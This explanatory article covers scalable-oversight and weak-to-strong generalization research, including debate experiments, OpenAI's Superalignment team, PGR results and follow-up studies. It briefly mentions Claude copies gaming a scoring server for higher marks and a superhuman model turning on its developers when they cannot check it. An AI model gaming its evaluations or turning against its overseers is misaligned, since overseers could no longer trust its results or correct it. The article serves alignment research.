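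People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate, while consultancy left it almost unchanged, at 51.3% before and 48.8% after. The improvement is statistically significant but less impressive than it sounds, because 57.6% is not far above chance. The debate group also started below 50%, so random guessing would have raised its score, which was not true of the consultancy group.

The models responded less consistently. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop just short of statistical significance. Three other commercial models showed no significant change. Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Most of these models started with far more knowledge of the topics than the people had, which makes them odd substitutes for non-experts. They had little room to improve, and debate could easily lead them to abandon a correct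 answer.

Carro and colleagues tried to correct for this by telling models in a prompt what to believe. When told to hold a false belief, Claude Sonnet 4 chose the true statement 13.1% of the time before the debate and 8.1% after it, while Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 3.5% to 20.2%. These figures are hard to interpret because a model that keeps a false belief may be unpersuaded or may just be following the prompt, whereas a mistaken person has no such instruction to follow.

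The evidence supports using weaker models as stand-ins to find faults in an experiment and to compare many versions of a method, provided the model can follow the arguments and does not already know the answers. Measuring the size of any benefit to people still requires tests with people. One exception is when a developer intends to use a model as the judge in practice, because the model is then not standing in for anyone.

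In all of these experiments, the weaker model supervised at the time of use. It processed the arguments about each question, sometimes generated questions of its own, and gave a verdict, while the stronger model remained unchanged. Researchers can also have a weaker model label a set of examples in advance, then train the stronger model on them. The weaker model never questions the stronger model or judges its answers in this setup, and the outcome depends on what the stronger model learns from labels that are partly wrong.

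## How does a weak-to-strong experiment work, and why did OpenAI design it?

OpenAI's Superalignment team published the first experiment of this kind in December 2023. OpenAI had formed the team that July and disbanded it in May 2024.

### The Superalignment team

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced the team in July and gave it four years to solve the main technical problems of aligning superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people. OpenAI thought such systems could arrive within the decade. Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder and the chief scientist, led the team with Jan Leike, the head of alignment. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, over the four years.

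The team planned to align a superintelligence indirectly. It wanted to build an AI system roughly as good as a person at alignment research, run it on a great deal of computing power, and have it work out how to align more capable systems. In the podcast interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (AXRP, 2023), Leike divided this system's work into ordinary engineering, such as running experiments, and larger questions, such as which experiments would improve scalable oversight.

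Somebody would have to align the automated researcher first, and people might not be able to judge all of its work. The July announcement named two lines of research on this problem, scalable oversight and the study of how models generalize from supervised tasks to tasks that nobody can supervise.

The weak-to-strong design belongs to the second line. Collin Burns, a researcher on the team, came up with the idea. In *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight* (2023), Leike says he probably wouldn't have thought of it himself but quickly saw it was worth pursuing.

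OpenAI released the experiment's code with the paper and announced $10 million in grants, funded in partnership with Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. According to OpenAI's *Superalignment Fast Grants*, academic labs, nonprofits and individual researchers could apply for $100,000 to $2 million. Graduate students could get $150,000 for a year, half as a stipend and half for computing and research costs. Applicants needed no experience in alignment, and weak-to-strong generalization was the first suggested topic.

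In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike resigned and OpenAI dissolved the team. OpenAI said it was integrating the work more deeply into its other research teams, according to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024). Leike said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that OpenAI had not put enough computing power into the problem. Chief executive Sam Altman agreed that the company had a lot more to do, and president Greg Brockman wrote that it was willing to delay releases over safety concerns.

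The team apparently never received the promised computing power. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cites half a dozen anonymous sources who said that the team got far less than 20% and that managers routinely turned down its requests for more. One source said that nobody had specified how to calculate the 20%, so it could have meant 20% of the total each year or 5%. The same source said the shortage had held back the team's more ambitious ideas. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

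When the team closed, OpenAI moved its remaining members, about 25 people, to other work. Fortune (2024) reported that Burns and two of his co-authors, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and Jeffrey Wu, had also left the company by August. Leike went to Anthropic, where his new team also studies weak-to-strong generalization.

### The case for a new design

Burns and colleagues had divided earlier alignment research into theory about superhuman models and experiments on people supervising existing ones. In a talk a few days before the paper came out, Burns argued that theorists can aim at the problems they expect but lack the steady experimental feedback behind most recent progress in machine learning. Experimenters get that feedback, he said, but mostly on problems that today's models already have. He wanted what he called an analogous set-up, an experiment that researchers could run now and whose results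 would be qualitatively similar to those they would get with superhuman models.

In an appendix to the paper, Burns and colleagues advise researchers to list the assumptions behind a result, check how much the result changes when those assumptions change, and avoid methods that are likely to fail on more capable models. They prefer fine-tuning to prompting for this last reason, since a prompt encourages a model to continue text as people plausibly would, which may not bring out knowledge that people lack. They also think a good method should prove useful with existing models, but warn that experimental alignment research often puts immediate usefulness ahead of resemblance to the future problem.

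OpenAI's researchers list the 2022 sandwiching experiment among the studies that leave out the central difficulty. This seems a little harsh, since sandwiching was meant to reproduce that difficulty. But Bowman and colleagues had to find a task on which the available people were weaker than the available model, and the difference was modest. With two models, researchers can make the difference as large as they like.

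### The three steps

Suppose the task is to judge whether a proposed answer to a science question is correct. The researchers have thousands of questions, each with a proposed answer, and half the answers are right, so guessing scores 50%. They also have a small language model and a large one. Both have been pretrained, meaning they have learned to predict text, but neither has been trained further as an assistant.

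1. The researchers split the training data in two. They fine-tune the small model on the first half, using the correct labels, and then have it label the second half. It is now the weak supervisor.
2. They fine-tune the large model on the second half, using only the small model's labels. This gives them the strong student.
3. They take a fresh copy of the large model and fine-tune it on correct labels. Its performance is the strong ceiling.

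All three models then take the same test, which the researchers mark with the correct answers.

The split in the first step matters because a model can memorize the examples it trains on. If the small model labelled questions whose answers it had already seen, its labels would be more accurate than those it could produce for new questions. For the same reason, Burns and colleagues kept all examples that share a question in the same half.

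On the language tasks, the small model labels each answer with a probability that it is correct, such as 70%, so the student also learns from its supervisor's level of confidence. When to stop training also depends on how well the student matches the small model's labels on a separate set of examples, because stopping when the student gave the most correct answers would mean using the ground truth.

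The experiment imitates a world without correct answers, but the supervisor is still trained on them because it stands in for a person who already knows what it means for an answer to be correct, though they often can't tell whether a hard one is. A freshly pretrained small model hasn't yet learned which task the researchers want it to do, so they use the correct labels to teach it. The student is then trained only on the small model's labels, including the incorrect ones.

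OpenAI used models from the GPT-4 family as both the weak supervisor and the strong student. The paper's "GPT-2-level" supervisor is a much smaller relative of GPT-4, with the same general architecture and pretraining data, not the GPT-2 model that OpenAI released in 2019. The largest model in the series took about ten million times as much computing power to pretrain as the smallest.

### Measuring the result

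The student will usually score somewhere between its supervisor and the ceiling. Performance gap recovered (PGR) is the share of that distance it covers:

PGR = (weak-to-strong performance − weak performance) / (strong ceiling − weak performance)

If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling 90%, the student has closed 15 points of the 30-point gap, so its performance gap recovered (PGR) is 0.5. PGR is 0 if the student does no better than its supervisor and 1 if it reaches the ceiling. Because PGR is a proportion, researchers can use it to compare tasks of very different difficulty.

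PGR becomes unstable when the gap between the supervisor's score and the ceiling is small. Suppose the supervisor scores 88% and the ceiling is 90%. A student that scores 89% again has a PGR of 0.5. But on a test of 1,000 questions, chance typically moves a score in this range by about a point, which would change the PGR to 0 or 1. In the first example, the same point would have changed it by only about 0.03. The supervisor and ceiling scores are uncertain too, and chance could make them equal, which would leave PGR undefined.

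PGR also depends on how well the researchers train the comparison model. If careless training had left the ceiling at 80% in the first example, PGR would have been 0.75, even though the student was no better. Burns and colleagues describe the ceiling as roughly everything the strong model knows about the task, but training on thousands of correct labels may also teach the model something new, and PGR can't separate that from what the model already knew.

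### Why might a student outperform its supervisor?

Training rewards the large model for predicting the small model's labels, including the wrong ones. A large model that learned to do this perfectly would get exactly the small model's score, and Burns and colleagues say that plain training should produce this result with unlimited examples. Burns told his audience that he had conflicting intuitions and thought it was extremely unclear what would happen.

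The hope is that the large model can outperform the small model that labels its training data, because of what it learned in pretraining. Suppose three-quarters of the small model's labels are right. The large model could learn to predict whether an answer is correct, which would match 75% of the labels. It could also learn to predict the small model's labels, mistakes included, which could match all of them. The second rule fits better, but the large model may have to learn it from scratch, because predicting the small model's mistakes wasn't useful in pretraining. It may already represent whether a scientific claim is true, because that helps predict the next words in a textbook. With limited data and only a couple of passes through it, training may therefore settle on the first rule.

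On this account, the large model learns little from the labels about how to do the task. It can already judge many things, and the labels indicate which of them the researchers are asking about. Labels that are often wrong may still be good enough for that. This elicitation argument explains why a student could be right on questions that its supervisor got wrong.

Older research offered only partial support. Training one network on another's labels was a familiar technique, but the student was usually no more capable than its teacher. Burns and colleagues cite two exceptions in which the student was at least as capable, but those students also had correct labels and no pretraining. OpenAI's student has no correct labels, so if it outperforms its supervisor, the extra ability has to come largely from pretraining.

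Researchers had also written extensively about learning from labels with random mistakes. A small model's mistakes are harder to deal with because they depend on the question. For instance, if the small model always accepts an answer that repeats words from the question, the student can learn this habit as easily as anything else.

So the argument depends on the intended rule being easier for the large model to find than its supervisor's habits. This is plausible for scientific truth but less obvious for predicting which of two chatbot replies a person would prefer, where OpenAI's results were weakest.

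### Latent knowledge

In 2022 Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu had described a closely related problem, which they called eliciting latent knowledge. They asked how to get a superhuman model to report information that its answers may not reveal, even under worst-case assumptions. One danger they discussed was that a model trained on human judgements would learn to predict what a person would say, and so give a false answer whenever the person would have been mistaken, even if it had the information to answer correctly. The corresponding failure in a weak-to-strong experiment is that the student learns to imitate its supervisor's errors.

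Before he joined the OpenAI project, Burns had worked on this problem with Ye and colleagues. Their paper *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* proposed avoiding human judgement altogether by looking for knowledge directly in the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text.

The weak-to-strong design has the same aim but lets researchers use bad labels. Burns and colleagues present it as a general way to study latent knowledge and honesty experimentally. It sets an easier standard than Christiano, Cotra and Xu did, because a student with a high average score can still imitate its supervisor on the questions where imitation would do the most harm.

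### How the design differs from sandwiching

Burns and colleagues say their set-up resembles sandwiching, "which uses weak and strong humans", and cite Cotra's 2021 post and Samuel Bowman's post on artificial sandwiching. Their set-up is closer to Cotra's proposal than to the experiment Bowman's team ran in 2022.

| | Cotra's proposal | 2022 experiment | Weak-to-strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | Non-experts, with whatever help the researchers can devise | Non-experts talking to the model | A small model, without help |
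| What the supervisor produces | Feedback for training the model | Answers to the questions | Labels for training the large model |
| Does the stronger model change? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Standard of comparison | The same model, supervised by experts | An answer key and published expert scores | The same model, trained on correct labels |

The weak-to-strong design has equivalents of the training and the expert-supervised model that the 2022 experiment left out. If the student falls short, researchers can therefore see how much better the same model does with good labels. But the design has no human participants, so it also leaves out the questioning, critiques and debates that sandwiching researchers had worked on.

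In a LessWrong post, the researcher Ansh describes scalable oversight and weak-to-strong generalization as separate answers to the same problem. Scalable oversight makes the supervisor stronger, while weak-to-strong methods get the model to learn the right thing from a supervisor that stays weak. Ansh wanted researchers to combine the two freely and evaluate both the way a sandwiching experiment does.

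Testing weak-to-strong training together with methods such as debate and critiques was difficult in practice. A model that takes part in a debate or reads critiques has to follow basic instructions, and in 2023 only the most capable models did this well enough. OpenAI's smallest supervisors were far below that level. Weak-to-strong experiments are most interesting when the models differ greatly in capability, so the two kinds of research needed different pairs of models.

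Leike's post gives examples of how the approaches might be combined once that changes. People could judge a set of debates, and developers could then use the best available weak-to-strong method to train their most capable model to extend those judgements to new debates. Developers could also train a model with scalable oversight and use a weak-to-strong reward model to check it.

Leike preferred to use the method as a check rather than rely on it alone. On a task that nobody can evaluate, developers would have to take what he called a "leap of faith" that the model had learned the right thing. A superhuman model would probably recognize this moment, and it would be a natural time to turn on its developers. A member of Burns's audience had raised a milder form of this worry by asking how anyone would know that the student had understood its supervisors' intent. Burns replied that researchers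 might look at how many different rules fit the same labels. If those rules led to very different answers, nobody should trust the one the model happened to learn. He left this mostly to future work.

### What the design makes easier

According to Burns and colleagues, the experiment works with any pair of models, so a university group can run it on small ones, and researchers can measure how the result changes with the size of either model. They also say it produces results quickly because it needs no human participants. Bowman had made the same point about artificial sandwiching, but that method requires the weaker model to act as a competent judge, while a weak-to-strong experiment only requires it to produce labels.

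The researchers also say the design suits any task of interest, but the task must have ground truth, as in the 2022 experiment. They tried it on 22 language datasets, chess puzzles and the human preference data behind ChatGPT. For the preference data, the ground truth is what OpenAI's human raters chose. The experiment can include Cotra's fuzzy tasks only by treating such human judgments as ground truth, and a student that reached the ceiling would have learned to agree with raters who may be wrong.

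A successful method could be useful before superhuman models exist. If GPT-3-level supervision could make GPT-4 follow instructions properly, developers could spend much less on human feedback. Burns and colleagues suggest this as a milestone, but note that reaching it would not be enough to align a superintelligence.

Fast experiments also make it easy to try many methods and keep whichever scores best, which Eliezer Yudkowsky had warned about in comments on Cotra's draft. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that they checked their students against the ground truth many times while developing their methods. To limit this problem, they kept GPT-4 and about half of the language datasets out of development, so they could test the finished methods on a model and tasks they had not used to choose them.

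## What did OpenAI's weak-to-strong experiments find?

In nearly all of Burns and colleagues' experiments, the strong student outperformed the weak supervisor that had labelled its training data, but the size of the improvement varied by task. On language questions, GPT-4 trained on labels from a GPT-2-level supervisor typically recovered about half of the gap between the supervisor's performance and that of GPT-4 trained on correct labels. When models had to predict which chatbot reply people would prefer, the students usually recovered about a tenth of the corresponding gap.

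### Three kinds of task

The 22 language datasets cover subjects such as ethics, common sense and whether a text is positive or negative. The researchers turned all of them into yes-or-no questions. For example, a multiple-choice question became two items, one with the right answer and one with a wrong answer.

The chess puzzles came from the website Lichess. Each model received the moves that led to a position and had to write the best next move. The models had seen chess games in pretraining, but only games between fairly strong players, who do not always find the best move. The supervisor trained on 50,000 puzzles and then labelled another 50,000 for the student.

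In the reward modelling task, the model read a conversation and two possible replies, and predicted which reply OpenAI's human raters had preferred. Burns and colleagues measured only how accurate the predictions were and did not train a chatbot on them.

### Plain training on weak labels

The researchers first trained the student on the supervisor's labels without any special method, an approach they call naive finetuning. Since the models span seven orders of magnitude in pretraining compute, they could vary the sizes of the supervisor and the student separately.

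| Task | Performance gap recovered (PGR) | As the student gets larger |
|---|---|---|
| Language questions | More than 20% even across very wide gaps, often above 50% for the largest students | Rises |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest supervisors, above 40% for some narrow gaps | Falls |
| Reward modelling | Usually about 10%, almost never above 20% | Changes little |

On language questions and chess, larger supervisors also led to a higher PGR. When the supervisor's size was fixed, larger students recovered a larger share of the available performance on language questions, but a smaller share on chess. The language results are the most encouraging, because if that trend continued, weak supervision would not become less effective as models improved.

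In chess, a large student model trained on a much weaker supervisor's moves sometimes solved fewer puzzles than the same model without this training. PGR doesn't measure this drop because it compares the student with its supervisor, not with the model before this training.

In reward modelling, accuracy ranged only from roughly 60% to 72%, even for large models trained on the raters' real choices. Recovering a tenth of the performance gap therefore adds about one percentage point at most. PGR stayed low even when supervisor and student were fairly close in size, so large size differences do not explain the poor result.

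Burns and colleagues give two different figures for GPT-4-sized students on the language questions. They say GPT-4 typically recovers about half the gap with a GPT-2-level supervisor, but they also report a median of about 25% for the smallest supervisor and the largest student. The smallest supervisor may be weaker than GPT-2 level, which would explain the difference. However, they say their best method raises the share recovered to nearly 80% in both cases, so it is unclear whether the method roughly triples that share or increases it by a little over half.

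### Letting the student disagree

That method is the auxiliary confidence loss. A loss is the penalty that training tries to reduce, and plain training penalizes the student for departing from the supervisor's label even when the label is wrong. The confidence loss adds a second term, which rewards the student for being confident in its own current answer:

L(f) = (1 − α) · CE(f(x), f_w(x)) + α · CE(f(x), f̂_t(x))

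- x is a training example, such as a question with a proposed answer.
- f(x) is the probability the student gives that the answer is correct.
- f_w(x) is the probability the weak supervisor gave, which serves as the label.
- t is a threshold, and f̂_t(x) is the student's own answer rounded to a firm yes or no. It is 1 if f(x) is above t and 0 otherwise.
- CE is cross-entropy, a standard penalty that grows as the student's probability moves away from its target.
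- α is the weight on the student's own answer. It rises from 0 to its full value over the first fifth of training. The full value is 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others.

Adding the two terms has the same effect as training the student on a weighted average of the two answers, (1 − α) · f_w(x) + α · f̂_t(x).

Suppose a proposed answer is correct, but the supervisor gives it a probability of 0.3. The student gives it 0.8, and the threshold is 0.5, so the student's rounded answer is 1. Training on the supervisor's label alone would pull the student towards 0.3. With α at 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825, so the student becomes slightly more confident. With α at 0.5, the target is 0.65, which lowers the student's confidence but doesn't change its answer.

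The same mechanism can also entrench a mistake. If the student gives a correct answer a probability of 0.4 and the supervisor gives it 0.7, the student's rounded answer is 0 and the target with α at 0.75 is 0.175, so training pushes the student further from the right answer. The method therefore needs a student whose answers are usually better than its supervisor's. This probably explains why the method did slightly worse than plain training when the student was smaller, and why α starts at 0, so that the student can first learn the task from the supervisor's labels.

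The student could also become confident that every answer is correct. To prevent this, the researchers set the threshold so that exactly half the examples in each batch counted as a yes. This rarely made much difference, but it helped considerably in a few cases. The method relies on knowing that about half the answers are correct, which was true here because the researchers had balanced the datasets. For other datasets, they suggest estimating the share of correct answers from the supervisor's labels. The balancing is practical only when there are few possible answers, so it is hard to apply to open-ended writing.

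The confidence loss raised the median PGR on language questions from about 25% to nearly 80% with the smallest supervisor and the largest student. On many datasets, the student came close to the ceiling. The method helped little or hurt performance when supervisor and student were similar in size, and on datasets where larger models did worse even with correct labels. It also did not work on ChatGPT's preference data.

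Burns and colleagues say in their announcement of the results that the student typically performed somewhere between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, so even a PGR of 80% left it well short of GPT-4. The missing fifth of the gap was therefore at least as large as the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on these tasks, which is a large loss for anyone who wants to use the stronger model for work that the weaker one can't do.

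### Do smaller models show the same effect?

Researchers outside OpenAI could not use the GPT-4 series, but they could repeat the experiment with open models. EleutherAI, a research group that studies such models, did this in *Weak to strong*, using a supervisor with 0.5 billion parameters and a student with 8 billion. The student outperformed the supervisor on all 21 datasets that left room for improvement, so the basic effect does not depend on OpenAI's models.

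The evidence for the confidence loss was weaker. The loss beat plain training on 16 of the 21 datasets, but the average improvement was not statistically significant (p = 0.135). This is consistent with OpenAI's result, because EleutherAI estimated that OpenAI's experiments had shown little benefit at these model sizes. However, the original study's most impressive result came from models that few outsiders could test.

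*Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* (2025) tested the confidence loss on data about harmless replies, which is closer to reward modelling. It reports only a slight improvement, using models from the small GPT-2 series and a lower weight of 0.2 on the student's own answers.

### Smaller steps for chess

On chess puzzles, plain training worked reasonably well when the gap between the weak and strong models was small, but badly when it was large. Burns and colleagues therefore tried bootstrapping, an older idea in alignment research. A small model labels puzzles for a slightly larger one, which then labels new puzzles for an even larger one, and so on up to the largest model.

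A hypothetical example shows why this could help. Suppose four models of increasing size would solve 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of puzzles if trained on correct moves. If the smallest supervises the largest directly and the PGR is close to 0, the largest will solve about 20%. If each model instead supervises the next one up, and each student closes 40% of the gap between its supervisor's score and the score it would reach if trained on correct moves, the second model solves 28%, the third about 41% and the largest about 56%.

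The experiment used two intermediate models and a fresh set of 50,000 puzzles for each step. Bootstrapping raised PGR, especially for the largest students. Accuracy levelled off as students got larger with plain training, but kept rising with bootstrapping.

In preliminary tests, bootstrapping brought only small improvements on language questions and none in reward modelling. Burns and colleagues find this unsurprising, because a wide gap between supervisor and student had not lowered PGR in those settings, so splitting it into smaller steps could help little. They conclude that simple bootstrapping will not be enough to align models much smarter than their supervisors. In the conference version of the paper, they also suggest checking whether a longer chain might cause "model collapse", in which models get worse by training on other models' output.

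### Reading the replies before judging them

Reward modelling needed a different method. Results were poor, possibly because comparing two chatbot replies does not come naturally to a model trained to predict text. The model may have the relevant knowledge, but not organized in a way that training on labels can easily bring out.

Burns and colleagues tried to make the task more familiar to the student with generative finetuning. Before showing it any labels, they trained it to predict the text of the conversations and replies in the preference data. They left out the human ratings and included both the best and worst replies, so this step would not reveal which replies people had preferred.

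The extra training raised PGR by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points. It also improved models that learned from correct labels, so the researchers gave the ceiling model the same training to avoid overstating the benefit.

The student still fell far short of the ceiling. Some of the improvement may also have come from the replies rather than the supervisor's labels, because people or stronger models had written some of the replies, and a student can learn from predicting good ones. Burns and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest collecting replies only from weaker models in future.

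### Methods that did not help

Many other methods failed to beat plain training in preliminary tests, though Burns and colleagues did not tune them thoroughly and think some might still work. These included limiting how much training could change the student, averaging its parameters over the course of training, and rewarding it for giving the same answer to a question and its own rephrasing of that question.

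Training the student only on the labels its supervisor was most confident in helped when the labels were very bad, at around 60% accuracy, but stopped helping once they reached 70% to 80%. This failure was more surprising because the supervisor's confidence was a fairly good guide to its accuracy, so the filtering should have removed many mistakes. A likely explanation is that it also removed most of the data, since it kept only the most confident 5% to 20% of examples in each class.

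Later researchers returned to the idea of choosing which labels to trust. *Trust Functions* (2026) proposes training a separate network to identify reliable labels from a model's internal activations, because the model's stated confidence may be misleading. EleutherAI tried removing the 10% of labels that conflicted most with a simple classifier trained on the student's activations, but this generally did worse than plain training. It also had the trained student relabel its own data to train a fresh copy of itself, which did not help consistently either.

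### When the student learns its supervisor's mistakes

With unlimited data, plain training should turn the student into a copy of its supervisor, and the experiments showed this starting to happen. When the gap between the models was wide, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell, even within the first pass through the training data.

A model overfits when it fits its training data too closely to do well on new data, usually by memorizing examples it has seen many times. In OpenAI's experiments, the student's accuracy began to fall before it had seen any example twice, so it was learning the kind of mistake its supervisor makes.

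To measure the damage, the researchers stopped training when the student gave the most correct answers. On language questions, PGR was then about 15 percentage points higher than at the end of training. It was also about 10 points higher than when they stopped at the point where the student best matched the supervisor's labels, a rule that a real supervisor could use. In reward modelling, stopping at the ideal point raised PGR by about 5 points. These figures may be slightly too high, because the best of many noisy measurements is often high partly by chance.

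Burns and colleagues call ideal stopping cheating because it uses the ground truth, and they include it only to show how much better training could be. In reward modelling, combining generative finetuning with ideal stopping would raise PGR to about 30% to 40%, but only the finetuning is available in practice.

The confidence loss provided part of the same benefit without ground-truth labels. For wide gaps on language questions, ideal stopping improved PGR over the usable rule by 15 points with plain training but only about 5 points with the confidence loss, so continued training hurt students trained with that loss less. A theoretical study, *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), also concludes that the strong model should not be trained excessively and that it benefits from a supervisor whose confidence matches its accuracy.

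### Agreement between student and supervisor

Burns and colleagues also measured how often the student and supervisor gave the same answer on the test questions. If the supervisor is right on 70% of yes-or-no questions, a perfect student would agree with it on exactly those 70%. If the two agree on 80%, they are both wrong on at least 10% of the questions, so the student shares at least a third of the supervisor's mistakes.

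On all three kinds of task, students given plain training often agreed with the supervisor at a rate noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy, so they were copying some of its errors. The confidence loss reduced agreement mainly on questions that the supervisor got wrong, as intended. In a few cases, students agreed with the correct answers more often than with the supervisor, even though they had trained only on the supervisor's labels.

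The more unexpected finding was that larger students copied fewer mistakes, even though they had more capacity to fit errors and were trained to match the labels in the same way as smaller students. Burns and colleagues suggest that it is hard for models to reproduce other models' mistakes when data is limited, and they note that earlier studies of training one network on another's output found something similar.

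This supports the elicitation argument, but it may make the results look better than they would with human supervisors, because a model trained on human writing might imitate human mistakes more easily.

### Was the knowledge easy to reach anyway?

If a simple request is enough to get GPT-4 to answer correctly, a high PGR is little evidence that weak supervision is powerful. Burns and colleagues checked this on seven language tasks by prompting the models instead of training them. Each prompt described the task, either alone or with five solved examples.

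Prompting worked badly for most models, but for the largest ones, a prompt with five correctly answered examples did about as well as training on correct labels for many tasks. The knowledge needed for those tasks was therefore fairly easy to elicit, at least in the models with the most impressive weak-to-strong results.

When the weak supervisor supplied the answers to the five examples in the prompt, the largest students did worse than with correct answers, but they matched or beat students given plain training on weak labels. Training with the confidence loss generally did better than either method. EleutherAI suggests that plain training on weak labels may already have elicited nearly everything its student knew about these tasks, which would explain why so few modifications helped.

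A related experiment looked at what weak labels change inside a model. The researchers used a linear probe, a very simple classifier that reads the model's activations and can find a concept only if the model represents it in a straightforward way. They trained the probe on correct labels each time:

| What the researchers trained | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| A probe on the original model | 72% |
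| A probe on the model after training on weak labels | 78% |
| The whole model on correct labels | 82% |

Training on weak labels made the correct answer easier to read from the student's activations, closing 60% of the gap between the original probe and full training. The probe was also noticeably more accurate than the student's own answers. The activations therefore contained more correct information than the answers showed, but extracting it this way required correct labels. Burns and colleagues suggest looking for a probe that can do the same with weak labels.

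Prompting may have been unusually effective because the models had probably seen similar questions in pretraining. To test whether weak-to-strong generalization needs such exposure, Burns and colleagues ran a small experiment with images. The supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. The students were two DINO models, which had learned from images without labels and so had never seen an example of the task.

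AlexNet classified 56.6% of test images correctly. Trained on its labels, the smaller student reached 60.7% against a ceiling of 63.7%, and the larger one reached 64.2% against a ceiling of 74.9%. The larger student was more accurate but recovered a smaller share of its gap, with a PGR of about 42% compared with about 58% for the smaller one. In this experiment, the researchers trained only a simple classifier on top of each student and left the rest of the model unchanged.

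### What a real supervisor would not know

Some of the study's uses of ground truth don't weaken the argument, because they serve only to measure the result. These include the strong ceiling, the ideal stopping point and the probes trained on correct labels.

No method worked well in all three settings. The confidence loss worked on language questions, bootstrapping on chess, and generative finetuning in reward modelling. Burns and colleagues learned this by scoring the students against the ground truth. Someone with a new task and no ground truth would have to choose a method without knowing whether it helps, does nothing or makes the model worse. EleutherAI draws the same lesson from its own uneven results and argues that developers would need a signal more reliable than ordinary human supervision to confirm that a student had learned the right thing.

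The researchers adjusted their settings on only eight of the language datasets and without using GPT-4, so the large improvement from the confidence loss on GPT-4 is unlikely to have come from repeated trial and error on that model.

This safeguard is weaker for the other tasks. There was only one collection of chess puzzles, so the new test used a larger model on the same kind of problem. The main result for generative finetuning came from a student at about GPT-3.5's level, so holding GPT-4 back did not test that result.

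### Will training from human feedback stop working?

Burns and colleagues draw two conclusions from the experiments. The first, as they put it in December 2023, is that plain RLHF "will likely scale poorly" to superhuman models without further work. They softened "will likely" to "may" in the version published at a machine learning conference in July 2024.

The more cautious wording fits the results better. The student recovered the least performance in reward modelling, the part of RLHF that learns from human judgement. PGR was low whether the gap between supervisor and student was narrow or wide, so the result is hard to attribute merely to an extremely weak supervisor. If human judgements supervised a superhuman model only as well as a small model's labels supervised these students, most of the superhuman model's ability to evaluate replies would go unused.

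But the result comes from one private preference dataset, in which the raters' choices counted as correct. The supervisors were small models imitating human raters, and the students slightly outperformed them. The researchers did not train a chatbot on any of these reward models. The result is therefore evidence that plain training leaves much of a model's ability unused, but it doesn't establish that such training would make a superhuman model behave dangerously.

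### Can researchers improve it?

The other conclusion is that ordinary research can make progress on the problem. The rise to nearly 80% on language questions is good evidence for this, because the method is simple and the researchers developed it without using the largest model. The improvements in chess and reward modelling are further evidence. Burns and colleagues call their methods proofs of concept and do not recommend using them in practice. *Trust Functions* notes that in later studies, too, students trained on weak labels have performed worse than models trained on correct ones.

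More recent work has produced a much higher score on a chat dataset, which is closer to the setting where OpenAI did worst. In Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers*, two people spent seven days improving four earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23, with a supervisor of 0.5 billion parameters and a student of 4 billion. Copies of Claude then spent five more days on the problem, doing 800 hours of research between them, and reached 0.97. The work cost about $18,000.

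The copies of Claude had access to a server that scored their attempts, an advantage that a supervisor of superhuman models would lack. Anthropic reports that the copies sometimes found unintended ways to raise their scores, and says the main difficulty now is designing measures that automated researchers can optimize without overfitting to them. The gains also vanished in production, according to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*.

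## What does the weak-to-strong analogy leave out?

In these experiments, a student model may outperform its supervisor for reasons that would not hold if people were supervising a superhuman model. Burns and colleagues named two such reasons, imitation saliency and pretraining leakage. The first is that the supervisor's mistakes may have been unusually hard for the students to copy. The second is that the students' pretraining data included human answers to many similar questions. Either one would make the results too optimistic.

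Burns and colleagues claimed only that their design removed one of the main differences between earlier experiments and the future problem, and they said that fixing the others was a key priority.

### Copying human mistakes

Suppose people label medical claims as true or false, and many of them believe a popular myth about colds. The myth will have appeared thousands of times in the human writing used to train a superhuman model, and the model will probably be very good at predicting what people think. It could easily learn to predict whether people would call a claim true, since that fits the labels better than the truth does, and its better knowledge would go unused.

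A concept is salient to a model if the model already represents it clearly before fine-tuning. Human opinion is likely to be salient to future models, whereas a small model's errors are not salient to GPT-4. If a small supervisor tends to misread sentences with two negatives, for example, GPT-4 has to learn this habit from the weak labels alone, because nothing in its pretraining required it to predict which sentences a much smaller model would misread.

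In EleutherAI's account, today's student models start with a bias toward the truth over their supervisor's habits. A model that started with a bias toward human opinion could lack this advantage, however much knowledge it had. OpenAI's finding that larger students copied fewer mistakes is therefore a poor guide to what would happen with human supervisors.

### Simulated supervisor errors

Burns and colleagues controlled the supervisor's errors in experiments to find out how much the results depend on the kind of mistake.

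They first tested a student that could copy its supervisor perfectly. They recorded a mid-sized model's activations on SciQ, a set of simple science questions. The supervisor was a simple classifier that used only the first part of each list of activations. The student was a similar classifier that used more of the list, so it could copy the supervisor by ignoring the extra numbers. After training on the supervisor's labels for 13,000 examples, the student was hardly more accurate than the supervisor, and it agreed with the supervisor far more often than the supervisor was right.

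The researchers then made labels that were just as inaccurate but had random mistakes. The student could not predict these mistakes, and it became substantially more accurate than the labels. When they added random mistakes to the labels of a supervisor that used 300 activations, the student filtered out those mistakes but kept the systematic ones, ending up about as accurate as the supervisor's original labels.

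Human labels probably contain both random and systematic errors. A student model can average out the noise from raters who click the wrong button, but it can learn a misconception that most raters share.

On the ordinary language datasets, Burns and colleagues made several sets of labels with the same number of mistakes but put the mistakes in different places, such as on the longest questions or on the questions that the strong ceiling model answered correctly with the most confidence. PGR varied widely between these sets. Students learned the mistakes on long questions much faster than they learned a real small model's mistakes. With random mistakes, they often kept improving throughout training. Knowing that human raters are right 80% of the time would therefore not be enough to predict how well a student trained on their labels would do.

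In the most extreme test, the researchers added the supervisor's verdict to every question, such as "I think this is incorrect. What do you think?" The student could then match its training labels just by copying the verdict in the question.

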